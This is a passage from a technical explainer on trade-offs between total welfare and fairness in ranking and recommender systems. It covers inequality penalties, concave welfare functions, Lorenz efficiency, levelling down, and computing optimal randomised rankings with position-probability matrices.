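However, no λ gives v the highest score, because v scores higher than x only when λ is above 0.356 and higher than y only when λ is below 0.094.

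The reason is visible on a graph with the gap on the horizontal axis and W on the vertical axis. Policies with the same value of W − λD lie on a line with slope λ, and maximising the objective means sliding this line upwards until it touches the last available point. Item v lies below the straight line from x to y, which has a height of 0.758 at a gap of 0.44. The line through v with slope λ therefore passes below x or y, whatever the value of λ.

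*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates the same problem with the example of a mining company. One site has only the first of two minerals, another has only the second, and a third, poorer site has some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies both kinds of customer, but it may not be the most valuable site at any pair of prices. Engineers have long known of this difficulty, and *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is devoted to it.

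Other rules can select v. With a cap of 0.5 on the gap, v is the best single item, because x exceeds the cap and y has less welfare. The Tchebycheff function can also select v. It measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and scores the policy by the largest result. The policy with the lowest score is chosen. If the ideal point is W = 0.84 with a gap of 0, and the welfare shortfall has 3.5 times the weight of the gap, then v scores 0.448, y scores 0.56, x scores 0.8 and z scores 1.89. In tests on *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning with several objectives, a smoothed version of this function was the most robust method when the trade-off curve was far from convex.

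Without randomising, replacing the cap with a penalty can also change the best value. With a cap of 0.5, the Lagrange formula gives 0.771, but the best single item within the cap has a W of only 0.712. Ye and colleagues use the equality of the capped and penalised values in their derivation, but it can fail because they treat each item as either in a user's list or out of it.

Randomising removes the problem. A mixture of 49% x and 51% y has the same gap as v but a W of 0.758. It gives group A 0.85 and group B 0.41, so both groups do better than under v. The survey argues that this holds generally. Mixtures fill in the straight lines between the corners of the trade-off curve, so any policy below those lines is worse than some mixture. No policy can lie above them, because it would be the best for some set of weights, and the platform would already have a corner at least as good for those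 weights. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) uses the same fact, that the policies weighted sums can find are enough to build all the efficient ones when randomisation is allowed.

Randomising is not always acceptable. The survey gives the example of choosing a patient's treatment by tossing a coin. In ranking, randomising does little for candidates whose recruiter looks at only one list.

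The way a system produces its rankings can also keep it off the curve. Most systems give each item a score and sort by it. Singh and colleagues prove that for some sets of items, no such scoring rule achieves the best value of the penalised objective, even if the scores include random noise. Total welfare is a sum of contributions from single items, but the gap between producer groups depends on which other items are in the list. Suppose the items within each group are identical. A fixed score must then put one whole group above the other, and either order is wrong for some combinations of items.

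### Seeing the curve before choosing

The designer can also postpone the choice of λ or c. The survey distinguishes three cases: the weights are known in advance, they become known later, or people look through the possible policies and pick one. In the last two cases, the computer has to return a set of policies. For x, y and z, the set consists of the three items and the mixtures of neighbouring pairs on the curve.

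This approach lets the decision-maker see the trade-offs before choosing one. Going from x to y closes most of the gap and loses 0.229 units of welfare per unit of gap closed, while going from y to z closes the rest and loses 3.8. Few people who saw both figures would choose a point between y and z, but someone who had fixed a cap of 0.05 in advance would end up at one. The approach needs more computation, and the full set can contain a huge number of nearly identical policies. The survey describes methods that keep only policies that differ by more than a set tolerance.

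Someone still has to choose a point on the curve. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) describes an automatic rule that takes the point nearest to the "utopia point", where every objective has its ideal value. Distance depends on the units of each objective, so choosing the scale is another way of choosing the exchange rate. Suppose the platform has ruled out z, so that the ideal combines the welfare of x with the gap of y. In the original units, the nearest policy shows x about 5% of the time. If the designer rescales both objectives to run from 0 to 1 between x and y, the nearest policy shows x half the time.

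### Diminishing returns in place of a gap

A concave welfare function combines the two goals without a separate disparity term by giving each extra unit of utility less weight the more a person already has. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a plain sum is the same whether everyone has 0.5 or half the population has 1 and the rest have 0. A concave function scores the equal distribution higher.

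For user groups, Wang and Joachims maximise Σ s_g f(u_g), where f can be any increasing concave function, such as the logarithm. With the logarithm, the objective in the example is 0.8 log(u_A) + 0.2 log(u_B). The best policy for this objective shows x 73% of the time and y 27%. It gives A a utility of 0.92 and B a utility of 0.31, so W is 0.797 and the gap is 0.61.

This mixture is the best one under the logarithm because it gives each member of A exactly three times the utility of each member of B. Moving from x towards y takes 0.3 from each member of A for every 0.4 it gives to each member of B. There are four members of A for each member of B, so together those four lose 1.2 units for every 0.4 that the member of B gains. The move is worthwhile only if a unit counts at least three times as much for a member of B as for a member of A. Under the logarithm, a small gain to someone with utility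 u counts in proportion to 1/u, so how much more a unit counts for a member of B is given by A's utility divided by B's. This ratio is 5 at x, which favours moving towards y, and 1.17 at y, which favours moving back.

The penalised objective, W − λD, fixes the ratio of B's weight per person to A's in advance. While A is ahead, the objective equals (0.8 − λ)u_A + (0.2 + λ)u_B, so the weights don't depend on how far behind B is. When λ passes 0.229, the ratio passes 3 and the whole policy switches at once.

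Wang and Joachims also show that total welfare is at least the inverse of f applied to the welfare score. At the best mixture, inverting the logarithm gives 0.739, while W is 0.797. Raising the score therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for total welfare. They then add a constraint for producers that gives each group of items average exposure in proportion to its average relevance. The complete problem, with a concave function for users and a strict constraint for producers, remains convex because both depend on the same quantities, the probabilities of each item appearing in each position.

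### From the sum to the worst-off

Do and colleagues use a family of functions with one parameter, α, and apply it to individual users and producers:

- f(u) = u^α when α is above 0
- f(u) = log(u) when α = 0
- f(u) = −u^α when α is below 0

At α = 1, this is the sum of utilities. The logarithm is used at α = 0 because (u^α − 1)/α approaches log(u) as α approaches 0, and subtracting a constant or dividing by a positive one does not change which policy is best. Maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. As α falls towards minus infinity, the best policy approaches the one chosen by the leximin rule, which maximises the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on. The first step alone is called the max-min rule.

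If everyone in the example has their group's utility, the balance point is where u_A/u_B equals 3^(1/(1−α)), provided some mixture of x and y has that ratio:

| α | Share of x | Utility to A | Utility to B | W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.80 |
| 0 (Nash) | 73% | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.797 | 0.61 |
| −1 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.735 | 0.34 |
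| −2 | 19% | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.710 | 0.23 |
| minus infinity (max-min) | 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.10 |

Above α = 0.32 the platform always shows x, and below about −6.1 it always shows y. In between, each value of α gives a different mixture. The platform never shows z, because the functions always rise with each person's utility and both groups prefer y to z.

Low values of α can greatly reduce total utility on real data. Do and colleagues tested a friend-recommendation task with 13,000 Twitter users, in which each person benefits both from the recommendations they receive and from being recommended. Lowering α from 1 to −5 raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth of users from 120 to 280, but total utility fell from about 17,000 to 6,400.

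If one person has zero utility under every policy, the product of utilities and the lowest utility are always zero, so neither can be used to compare policies, however much the policies differ for everyone else. Do and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to every utility before applying f.

### Lorenz efficiency

The power functions differ in how strongly they favour the worse-off, but they all rank some pairs of options the same way. The generalised Lorenz curve shows which pairs. It plots the running total of people's utilities, from the worst-off to the best-off. The table below gives these totals for four people from A and one from B. The last row is for the item from the first example that is worth 0.1 to A and 0.7 to B.

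| Item | Worst-off person | Worst two | Worst three | Worst four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| y | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| z | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 to A, 0.7 to B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The curves for x and y cross. Item y is better for the worst-off one or two people, and x is better for the worst-off three or more. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much priority the worst-off should have. But y is better than z at every point, so z is a poor choice whatever that judgement is.

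Do and colleagues call a policy Lorenz-efficient if no other policy has a curve at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. When producers matter too, a policy is Lorenz-efficient if no other policy does at least as well on both sides' curves and better on one. This is stricter than Pareto efficiency between people. The item in the last row is Pareto-efficient between people but not Lorenz-efficient, since even z has a higher curve. It gives one person a little more than any other item would, but four people lose a lot and end up with less than that person.

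Their Proposition 1 states that if α is below 1 on both sides and both sides have positive weight, every policy that maximises the welfare function is Lorenz-efficient. Moving from a lower curve to a higher one means giving some people more, moving utility from better-off to worse-off people, or both. Because the welfare function has diminishing returns, each of these changes raises the score. A policy with the highest score therefore cannot have another policy's curve above its own.

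### Generalised Gini functions

Changing α produces only Lorenz-efficient policies, but it does not necessarily produce all of them. In a large population, policies can differ in how they treat the worst-off 10%, the next 10% and so on, while α is a single number. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, use a more flexible family in which a person's weight depends on their place in the line from worst-off to best-off:

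g(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with 1 = w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and u₍ₙ₎ the highest. Equal weights give the plain sum, and a weight of 1 on the worst-off person with 0 on everyone else gives the max-min rule. If the weights fall in equal steps, the function in a large population is close to half the total multiplied by (1 − Gini). For producers, whose total exposure is fixed, maximising the function is equivalent to minimising the Gini index.

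The function is also a weighted sum of points on the generalised Lorenz curve, where the weight of each point is the difference between two neighbouring w's. A designer can therefore specify priorities directly, for example by dividing the weight between total utility and the utility of the worst-off 10%, which is easier to interpret than an α of −2.

Do and Usunier prove that every Lorenz-efficient policy maximises some function of this kind, combined across users and producers. They treat each point on the two curves as a separate objective. Randomised rankings make the problem convex, so maximising weighted sums of these objectives can find every efficient policy, just as it can once randomising has filled the space between x and y.

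The result allows ties, however, and one occurs in the example. With weights of 1 for the worst-off person and 1/3 for each of the other four, x and y both score 1.533, and so does every mixture of them. Any other weights select either x or y, unless they also give the worst-off person exactly three times the average weight of the rest. So these functions have the same jump as the penalised objective. In fact, because A is never behind, the penalised objective W − λD is itself a generalised Gini function for any λ from 0 to 0.8. Multiplying W by (1 − Gini), with groups counted by size, gives W − 0.16 × gap, which selects x because 0.16 is less than 0.229.

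### Where the penalty and the welfare function meet

The Atkinson index joins the two forms exactly. Saint-Jacques and colleagues model a decision-maker's satisfaction as the total of a metric multiplied by (1 − Atkinson). Written with averages, the formula for the index gives:

W × (1 − Atkinson) = (average of uᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

When α = 1 − ε, the right-hand side increases and decreases with the power function of Do and colleagues, so the two functions have the same best policy. The left-hand side equals W − W × Atkinson, which is a penalised objective with λ = 1 and W × Atkinson as the disparity measure. With ε = 2, x scores 0.556 and y scores 0.677. The mixture with 34% x scores 0.700, which is the highest possible and matches the row for α = −1.

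This makes the distinction between penalties and welfare functions less sharp. Subtracting an inequality term is compatible with Lorenz efficiency if the term has the right form and weight, but this isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary measure and an arbitrary weight λ.

Ye and colleagues interpret the same parameter as a tax rate. Their method, Tax-rank, applies to items and maximises the sum of γᵢvᵢ^(1−t)/(1 − t), where vᵢ is an item's exposure or expected clicks and γᵢ is its weight, such as an advertiser's bid. At t = 1, each term becomes γᵢ log vᵢ. The tax rate t corresponds to ε, and so to 1 − α. If a poorer item j gains one unit, the objective stays the same when a richer item i loses (γⱼ/γᵢ)(vᵢ/vⱼ)^t units. With equal weights, this loss is one unit at t = 0, and five units at t = 1 if the richer item has five times as much as the poorer one. As t grows, the objective approaches the max-min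 rule.

They describe utilities at t = 1 as proportional to the items' weights. This holds when items compete for a fixed total, as they do for exposure, but it does not hold for clicks in general. In their illustration with two equally weighted items, the expected clicks at t = 1 are in the ratio 2 to 5.

They argue that Tax-rank is easier to control than penalties and caps, which can cause abrupt changes in policy. They let the variables be probabilities. In a test on business recommendations from the review site Yelp, increasing t shifted the distribution of exposure in fairly even steps. With three other methods, the distribution changed very little or unevenly. One of them, by Do and colleagues, uses the same kind of power function, so some of the difference probably comes from the parameter values or the solver.

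Ye and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy a platform can lose at a given t, but it is too loose to help a large platform much. The guaranteed share of the original accuracy shrinks in proportion to |U|^(−t/(1+t)), where |U| is the number of users. With 10,000 users and t = 1, ignoring constants, the platform is guaranteed to keep at least 1% of its original accuracy.

### When a match needs both sides

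Dating and hiring services are harder because a recommendation succeeds only if both people respond. In *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, Tomita and Yokoyama (2025) define each person's utility as their expected number of matches and maximise (1/α) Σ uᵢ^α on each side of the market. Setting α to 1 gives the total expected number of matches, and lowering it towards 0 gives Nash welfare. They don't use negative values of α, so the family does not include the max-min rule. They measure unfairness mainly by envy, which occurs when someone would expect more matches if they had another person's positions in the lists shown to the other side.

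In simulations with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, maximising Nash welfare reduced the number of matches more when people had similar tastes. When tastes were independent, it produced 136.0 expected matches, compared with 136.4 for the method that maximises total matches, and it almost eliminated envy. When people largely agreed on who was attractive, it produced 79.6 expected matches instead of 90.5, but the number of envious pairs on the larger side fell from about 1,729 to 2.

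The parameter behaved less predictably on data from a speed-dating experiment with about 275 people on each side. When attention fell steeply with rank, α = 1 gave 54.8 expected matches and about 4,000 envious pairs on each side. Setting α = 0.4, which was meant to favour fairness, improved both results, with 65.1 matches and fewer than 200 envious pairs on each side. The method therefore did not find the true maximum at α = 1. The probability of a match is a product of choices on both sides, so the combined problem is not concave, and a solver that improves one side at a time can stop short of the best solution. A simple matching heuristic with no welfare parameter reached 83.2 matches on the same data.

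## Can a smaller gap leave every group worse off?

A smaller gap can leave every group worse off. Item z has no gap but gives each group 0.3, while y gives A 0.7 and B 0.6. A strict cap on the gap can force such a loss. To meet a cap of 0.05, the platform has to show y and z half the time each, which gives A 0.50 and B 0.45, less than each would get under y alone.

### How a penalty turns a gain into a loss

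While A is ahead, the penalised objective gives A's utility a weight of 0.8 − λ. This weight reaches zero at λ = 0.8, which is A's share of the population, and is negative above that. At λ = 1, the objective is −0.2u_A + 1.2u_B. A change that raised A's utility by 0.1 and left B's lists alone would lower the score by 0.02, so the platform would reject it even though it would make nobody worse off.

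The weight on A becomes negative once λ passes 0.8, but the platform switches from y to z only at λ = 3.8 because the move also lowers B's utility. Between 0.8 and 3.8, the platform avoids levelling down only because no available item lowers A's utility without also lowering B's. If the catalogue also had an item worth 0.6 to both groups, its score would be 0.60, compared with 0.68 − 0.1λ for y. The platform would switch to that item as soon as λ passed 0.8, although A would lose 0.1 and B would gain nothing.

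### Why an increasing welfare function avoids this

If f is increasing, maximizing the welfare function Σ s_g f(u_g) rules out levelling down with any set of items, not only with x, y and z. A change that makes one group better off and no group worse off raises at least one term and lowers none, so a policy that could still be changed in this way cannot have the highest score. Do and colleagues use the same argument for individual users and producers.

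Only an increasing function guarantees that no group loses unless another gains. Concavity is not enough, because W − λ|u_A − u_B| is also concave in the two utilities for any positive λ, and it still selects z when λ is large.

The max-min rule is a borderline case because it ranks y equal to an item worth 0.65 to A and 0.6 to B. The leximin rule ranks y higher.

The guarantee also applies only to the utilities that the system predicts. If the system badly underestimates how much both groups like y, it may show them something worse. Do and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss of welfare, and this limit grows in proportion to the overall size of the prediction errors. It is looser when some people have very low utility, because the welfare function is steepest at low utilities.

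### Equal utility when people are recommended to each other

The most extreme case that Do and colleagues construct is one of reciprocal recommendation, where a service recommends people to each other, as on a dating site. The service shows each of five people one other person. The only pairs that would match are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 4 and 5. Each person's utility is the expected number of matches from the person they see, plus the expected number from the people who see them.

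The best policy shows person 1 to persons 2 and 3, shows each of them to person 1 half the time, and shows persons 4 and 5 to each other. Person 1 has a utility of 3, persons 2 and 3 have 1.5 each, and persons 4 and 5 have 2 each.

To equalise these figures, the service has to change who sees whom. Let p be the probability that it shows person 1 a possible match, divided evenly between 2 and 3, and let q be the probability that it shows person 1 to each of them. Then:

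- utility of person 1 = p + 2q
- utility of person 2, and of person 3 = p/2 + q

Person 1 always has twice the utility of 2 or 3, since every match that 2 or 3 gets is also a match for 1. The three can be equal only if all have zero utility. To make 4 and 5 equal to them as well, the service has to stop showing 4 and 5 to each other. It can always do this by showing everyone people they would not match with.

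Proposition 3 states that, in such a case, a large enough penalty on inequality leaves every person worse off than a concave welfare function would, and that total utility falls to zero as the penalty grows. With W as the average utility of the five people and D as the standard deviation, the results are:

| λ | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 | Persons 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.19 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
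| Just below 3.74 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Above 3.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between λ = 2.19 and λ = 3.74, persons 1, 2 and 3 lose utility and nobody gains. Utilities drop suddenly to zero because scaling all of them by the same factor scales both the average and the standard deviation by that factor. Once λ is so large that every other distribution has a negative score, the best choice is zero for everyone.

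Real services have much more varied matches, so a complete collapse is unlikely. But Do and colleagues found a milder version in their test on Twitter data. When they put a large weight on equal utility, the method could no longer help the worse-off users and only reduced the utility of the better-off.

Equalising exposure can also hurt everyone on such a service. In another of their examples, one popular person is the only possible match for everybody else. With 11 people, the best policy shows the popular person to the other ten, and shows each of the ten to the popular person a tenth of the time. The popular person has a utility of 11 and the others have 1.1 each. If the service must show everyone equally often, the ten mostly see each other, which is useless to them. The popular person's utility falls to 2 and the others' to 0.2, so everyone loses more than 80% of their matches.

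### Exposure in proportion to quality

Proposition 2 shows that giving items exposure in proportion to their quality can lower user utility and make exposure less equal at the same time. Quality here means the total value that users place on an item. Many researchers prefer proportional exposure, which seems to protect users because better items get more attention.

A service has 11 users and 11 items, and shows each user one item. Each user has a different favourite, worth 1 to that user. The eleventh user's favourite is also worth 0.5 to each of the other ten users. All other values are zero. If the service shows everyone their favourite, every user gets the highest possible utility and every item is shown exactly once. This is the best allocation under any concave welfare function.

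But the eleventh item has a quality of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, while the others have a quality of 1 each. Total quality is 16, so the eleventh item is entitled to 6/16 of the 11 viewings, or 4.125. One comes from its own fan, and the other 3.125 have to come from the ten users who prefer other items. The service therefore shows each of these users the eleventh item 31% of the time, which lowers each user's utility to 0.84. The other ten items get 0.69 viewings each, a sixth of what the eleventh item gets.

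In larger versions of the example, the popular item displaces favourites a third of the time, and total user utility approaches 5/6 of its maximum. The popular item's producer gains exposure, so this isn't levelling down if producers' interests count. The result is still poor by the standards of Lorenz efficiency for both users and producers, because users lose utility and the producers with less exposure lose some of it.

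Someone who believes that producers deserve exposure for their quality could accept the unequal result. But the measure of quality would still be questionable, because it gives the eleventh item credit for being a second choice, and a service with one slot has no use for a second choice when it can show the first.

### Fairness constraints that hurt both groups

The problem also arises in classification. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019), a lender or similar decision-maker trains a classifier to sort people into "yes" and "no". A "yes" benefits the person who gets it, so a group's welfare is the share of its members who get one. The classifier is a support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between the two classes, placed to keep people far from it.

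A fairness constraint limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary to at most ε. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, so a smaller ε reduces how much further one group can be, on average, towards the "yes" side than the other. Researchers use this constraint instead of directly limiting differences in outcomes because it makes the problem convex.

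Hu and Chen trace how the decision for each person changes as ε gets smaller. Over some ranges, the decision boundary moves without passing anyone, so every decision stays the same. The learner's loss rises, and neither group benefits. At other points, a slightly smaller ε changes someone's decision from "yes" to "no" and nobody's from "no" to "yes". The learner and that person's group are worse off, and the other group gains nothing.

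Hu and Chen also tested this on the Adult dataset of census records, with men and women as the two groups. As they tightened the constraint, each group's share of positive decisions rose and fell irregularly, and some stricter settings were worse for both groups and for the learner. They conclude that a decision-maker who always prefers the stricter setting violates the Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option when everyone prefers it.

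How much of this applies to ranking depends on whose benefit is at stake. In their model, both groups can lose because the number of positive decisions is not fixed. Groups of users can likewise all lose utility in a ranking, but the groups being ranked cannot all lose exposure, because total exposure is fixed.

Ranking systems also often optimise a substitute measure, usually a smooth approximation of the intended objective, because positions in a list change in jumps. Improving the approximation may not improve users' actual utilities. The irregular curves, by contrast, come partly from the classifier's yes-or-no decisions and need not appear when a platform can randomise its rankings. If the platform maximises W − λD exactly, raising λ never increases D, but the worse-off group's utility can still fall, as it does when the platform moves from y to z.

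Hu and Chen suggest treating a set of decisions as the choice of a planner who gives each person a weight, and then asking whether those weights are defensible. This is a useful check on λ. The plain average gives each person a weight of 1. At λ = 1, the penalised objective gives each member of B a weight of 6 and each member of A a weight of −0.25, and few designers would defend a negative weight.

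### Objectives that count more than utility

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, show another way the same kind of failure can arise. They call a rule for scoring states of the world "welfarist" if the score depends only on people's utilities. They prove that if the score depends on anything else, and changes smoothly with the amount of some good, the rule will sometimes give the higher score to a state that everyone considers worse.

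The proof uses two states that give everyone the same utility but have different scores. Such a pair must exist, because otherwise the score would depend only on utilities. If everyone in the lower-scoring state gets a little more of some good they all want, everyone prefers the improved state to both original states. But if the addition is small enough, the score rises only slightly and remains below that of the other state.

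Suppose two producers offer equally good films, and a streaming service scores policies by average user utility minus half the difference in exposure between the producers. The first policy divides exposure equally and gives every user a utility of 0.70. The second has an exposure gap of 0.2, but each user sees one fewer advert and gets 0.71. The policies score 0.70 and 0.61, so the service chooses the first, although every user would be better off under the second.

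Whether this is a real violation depends on whose utility is counted. If producers value exposure, it is part of their utility, and the producer who gets less of it under the second policy is worse off. The theorem does not apply in that case because the two policies involve a conflict of interests. It does apply when the rule takes exposure into account but the people concerned don't value it. In the example with 11 people on a dating service, nobody benefits from being shown to someone they won't match with, yet equal exposure requires the service to show them anyway.

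Penalizing a gap in utilities can violate the Pareto principle for another reason. The objective W − λD selects z because it falls when A gains. The theorem doesn't cover this objective when D depends only on utilities, because W − λD then does too. *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1999) similarly exempts fairness notions that concern only the distribution of income. A limit on λ can prevent the violation. But if a rule gives exposure any weight for its own sake, however small, the theorem still guarantees that a conflict with the Pareto principle is possible.

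Economists disagree about how far the result extends. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on the article, accept it for a single society in which everyone's preferences are fixed. They object that welfarism in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, also requires every society to use the same function of utilities, which the theorem establishes only with further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree, but reply that their target is principles that use information other than utilities even within one society, such as making the punishment fit the crime. A platform choosing a ranking policy for its current users falls under the single-society case, so the dispute hardly affects the theorem's use here.

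### Reasons to care about the gap itself

Many people take the case of z as proof that the gap was the wrong thing to worry about. The standard version of this argument is the philosopher Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in at least one respect, because it would remove an inequality between them and blind people. Parfit found this hard to believe and described an alternative, the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, however well off others are. A concave welfare function expresses this idea mathematically.

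The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the implication but denies that it is absurd. Someone who cares about both equality and welfare can say that z is better than y in one respect but much worse overall. The objection also relies on the assumption that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Temkin rejects this assumption with the example of a world where wicked people fare better than saints. Many would call that unjust even if making the wicked less happy would help nobody.

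This reply fits the penalised objective well. With λ = 1, the designer penalises the gap and still chooses y over z. Temkin's position therefore doesn't require choosing z, but in principle it allows that choice if equality matters enough. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen go further and argue that a proper principle of equality never favours levelling down. In their view, equality matters because each person's good matters, so the principle itself should rank an outcome higher when everyone is better off in it.

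Relative standing can also affect how well off people are. If A's members hear about vacancies before B's do, the jobs may be gone by the time B's members apply. A worse list for A would then help B, but a measure based only on the quality of each person's own list would not capture this. Suppose each member of B loses k units of utility for every unit of gap. B's utility is then 0.6 − 0.1k under y and 0.3 under z, so B is better off under z if k is above 3, and moving to z would not be levelling down. A designer who makes this argument needs evidence that the harm is that large.

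Others think people have a claim to equal treatment whether or not it makes anyone better off. If a platform deliberately gave one ethnic group a worse service, its members would have a complaint that better lists alone might not resolve. On this view, the Pareto principle is not decisive, because it treats fairness as mattering only through people's preferences. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem shows that anyone who gives such claims independent weight has to accept that they may sometimes justify an outcome that everyone finds worse.

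Egalitarians also object to concave welfare functions. In the example, maximising Nash welfare leaves a gap of 0.61, and the power function with α = 0.5 leaves the original gap of 0.8. A more fundamental objection is that an increasing welfare function never falls when the better-off gain and no one else loses. If the platform found an item worth 7.0 to A and 0.6 to B, every such function would score it above y, although the gap would grow from 0.1 to 6.4. The wider gap seems harmless for films, but less so for job advertisements or political news, where one group's advantage can become power over another.

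Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that the field has adopted levelling down by default, though they don't rule it out in every case. In their cancer screening example, a system that misses more cancers in one group can equalise the rates by missing more in the other, and this would count as success under an equality measure. They find that researchers rarely report or analyse the harm in enough detail to justify it. The arguments for equality are strongest where people compete with each other or where a platform has wronged a group. Those arguments give little support for making someone's film recommendations worse or missing their cancer when no one else benefits.

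### Ways to prevent it

The simplest repair is to limit λ so that no group or person ever has a negative weight. The limit depends on the disparity measure:

| Disparity measure D | Largest λ that is always safe |
|---|---|
| A's lead over B, counted as zero if B is ahead | 0.8, A's population share |
| Absolute difference between A and B | 0.2, the smaller group's share |
| Standard deviation across n individuals | 1/√(n − 1) |
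| W × Gini index | 1 |
| DER | No fixed limit |

The limit on λ is lower when the penalty applies to the absolute difference than when it applies only to A's lead, because B might be the group that is ahead. If B is ahead, the objective is (0.8 + λ)u_A + (0.2 − λ)u_B, and B's weight is negative when λ exceeds 0.2. The platform moves from x to y only at λ = 0.229, so this limit would keep it at x. Penalising only A's lead solves the problem, provided the designer knows which group needs protection.

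For the standard deviation, the worst case is one person slightly ahead of many others who have equal utility. With 10,001 people, λ could be at most 0.01. For DER, there is no fixed limit on λ because DER depends on ratios. If all utilities are a tenth as large, a given change in someone's utility has ten times the effect on DER but the same effect on W. In the example, λ would have to exceed 64 before z was selected under a DER penalty, so the risk there is small.

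These limits are stricter than most catalogues require because they cover every possible set of items. A designer who has set a cap can use them as a warning sign instead. The shadow price of a cap just below 0.1 is 3.8, far above A's share of 0.8, so the platform should check whether the last reduction in the gap helped anyone.

Another repair sets a floor on each group's utility and maximises W subject to that floor. With a floor of 0.5, the platform shows x a quarter of the time and y otherwise, which gives A 0.775 and B 0.5. This method can't level down, because any policy better for one group and no worse for the other would also meet the floor and have a higher W. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose such floors, called "minimum rate constraints", for classifiers to make designers level up. One method that Do and colleagues use for comparison applies the same idea to producers by guaranteeing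 every item a set fraction of an equal share of exposure.

However, a floor has to be achievable, and no mixture of x, y and z gives B more than 0.6. A floor also doesn't limit the gap between groups that are above it. If the designer sets each group's floor at its current utility, a platform that now shows x cannot help B, because every other policy lowers A's utility.

The platform can also keep its original objective and, after finding a policy, look for another that gives no group less and at least one group more. Starting from z, this search would find y, but it would also find many other policies, and the choice among them affects how the gain is divided. If the platform takes the one with the highest W, it shows x three-quarters of the time and y otherwise. Group A, which was already better off in the original design, then rises from 0.3 to 0.925, while B stays at 0.3.

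To avoid this, the platform can first discard every policy that another policy beats for both groups, then choose the one with the smallest gap from those that remain. In the example, only x, y and their mixtures remain, and y has the smallest gap. The platform could instead use equal exposure in the second step without violating the Pareto principle among the people whose utilities the first step compares. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the procedure doesn't give each policy a fixed score, and whether it keeps a policy depends on which alternatives are available.

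In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) respond to Hu and Chen's result by making welfare an explicit goal. They maximize a weighted sum of the company's profit and the total welfare of the people affected. If both weights are positive, this never selects a policy with lower profit and lower total welfare than an available alternative. But total welfare can rise even when one group loses, so a platform with this objective would need a welfare floor or a concave welfare function to protect a small group.

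## How are the best trade-offs computed over millions of possible rankings?

Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Randomising the ranking means solving for the probability of each order, so even one page of 20 search results has too many unknowns for a computer to list in practice. A platform that does not randomise has to search among the orders, and exact methods such as mixed-integer programming slow down quickly as lists grow.

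Producers add a second difficulty because their exposure is summed over everyone's lists, while a user's utility depends only on that user's own list. The best list for one person therefore depends on what the others see. One shortcut is to apply the exposure rule to each person's list separately, but Do and colleagues point out that this is inefficient. Suppose 10 users each have a different favourite among 10 items, worth 1 to them, while every other item is worth 0.1. If each user sees their favourite, all the items get equal exposure and everyone has a utility of 1. If each user's own list must share exposure equally, everyone sees their favourite only a tenth of the time, and utility falls to 0.19 with no gain in exposure for any producer.

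The main solutions all take predicted relevance as given. A platform that can learn outcomes only from experiments needs other tools, such as Bayesian optimisation.

### A matrix of position probabilities

Under the position-based model, average utility depends only on how often each item appears at each position. Wang and Joachims therefore replace the n! unknown probabilities with an n × n matrix (400 entries for 20 items), with a row for each item and a column for each position. Each row adds up to 1 because every item is always somewhere in the list, and each column adds up to 1 because every position always holds one item.

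If P(i, k) is the probability that item i is at position k, r_g(i) is its average relevance to group g, and θ(k) is the attention that position k receives, then:

u_g = Σᵢ Σₖ r_g(i) × P(i, k) × θ(k)

Group utility and item exposure are both weighted sums of the entries. Maximising total welfare under limits on exposure is therefore a linear program, which standard solvers handle well. Maximising Σ s_g f(u_g) with a concave f is a convex program, and solvers can find its global optimum too.

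For example, a platform ranks three items, a, b and c, with average relevance 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The three positions get attention of 1, 0.5 and 0. Sorting by relevance gives a total welfare of 1.3, but c gets no exposure at all. The platform decides to guarantee b an exposure of at least 0.55 and c at least 0.15. One optimal matrix is:

| Item | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
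| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| c | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 |

Total welfare is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.175. No policy can do better, because all the exposure beyond the two guarantees already goes to the most relevant item.

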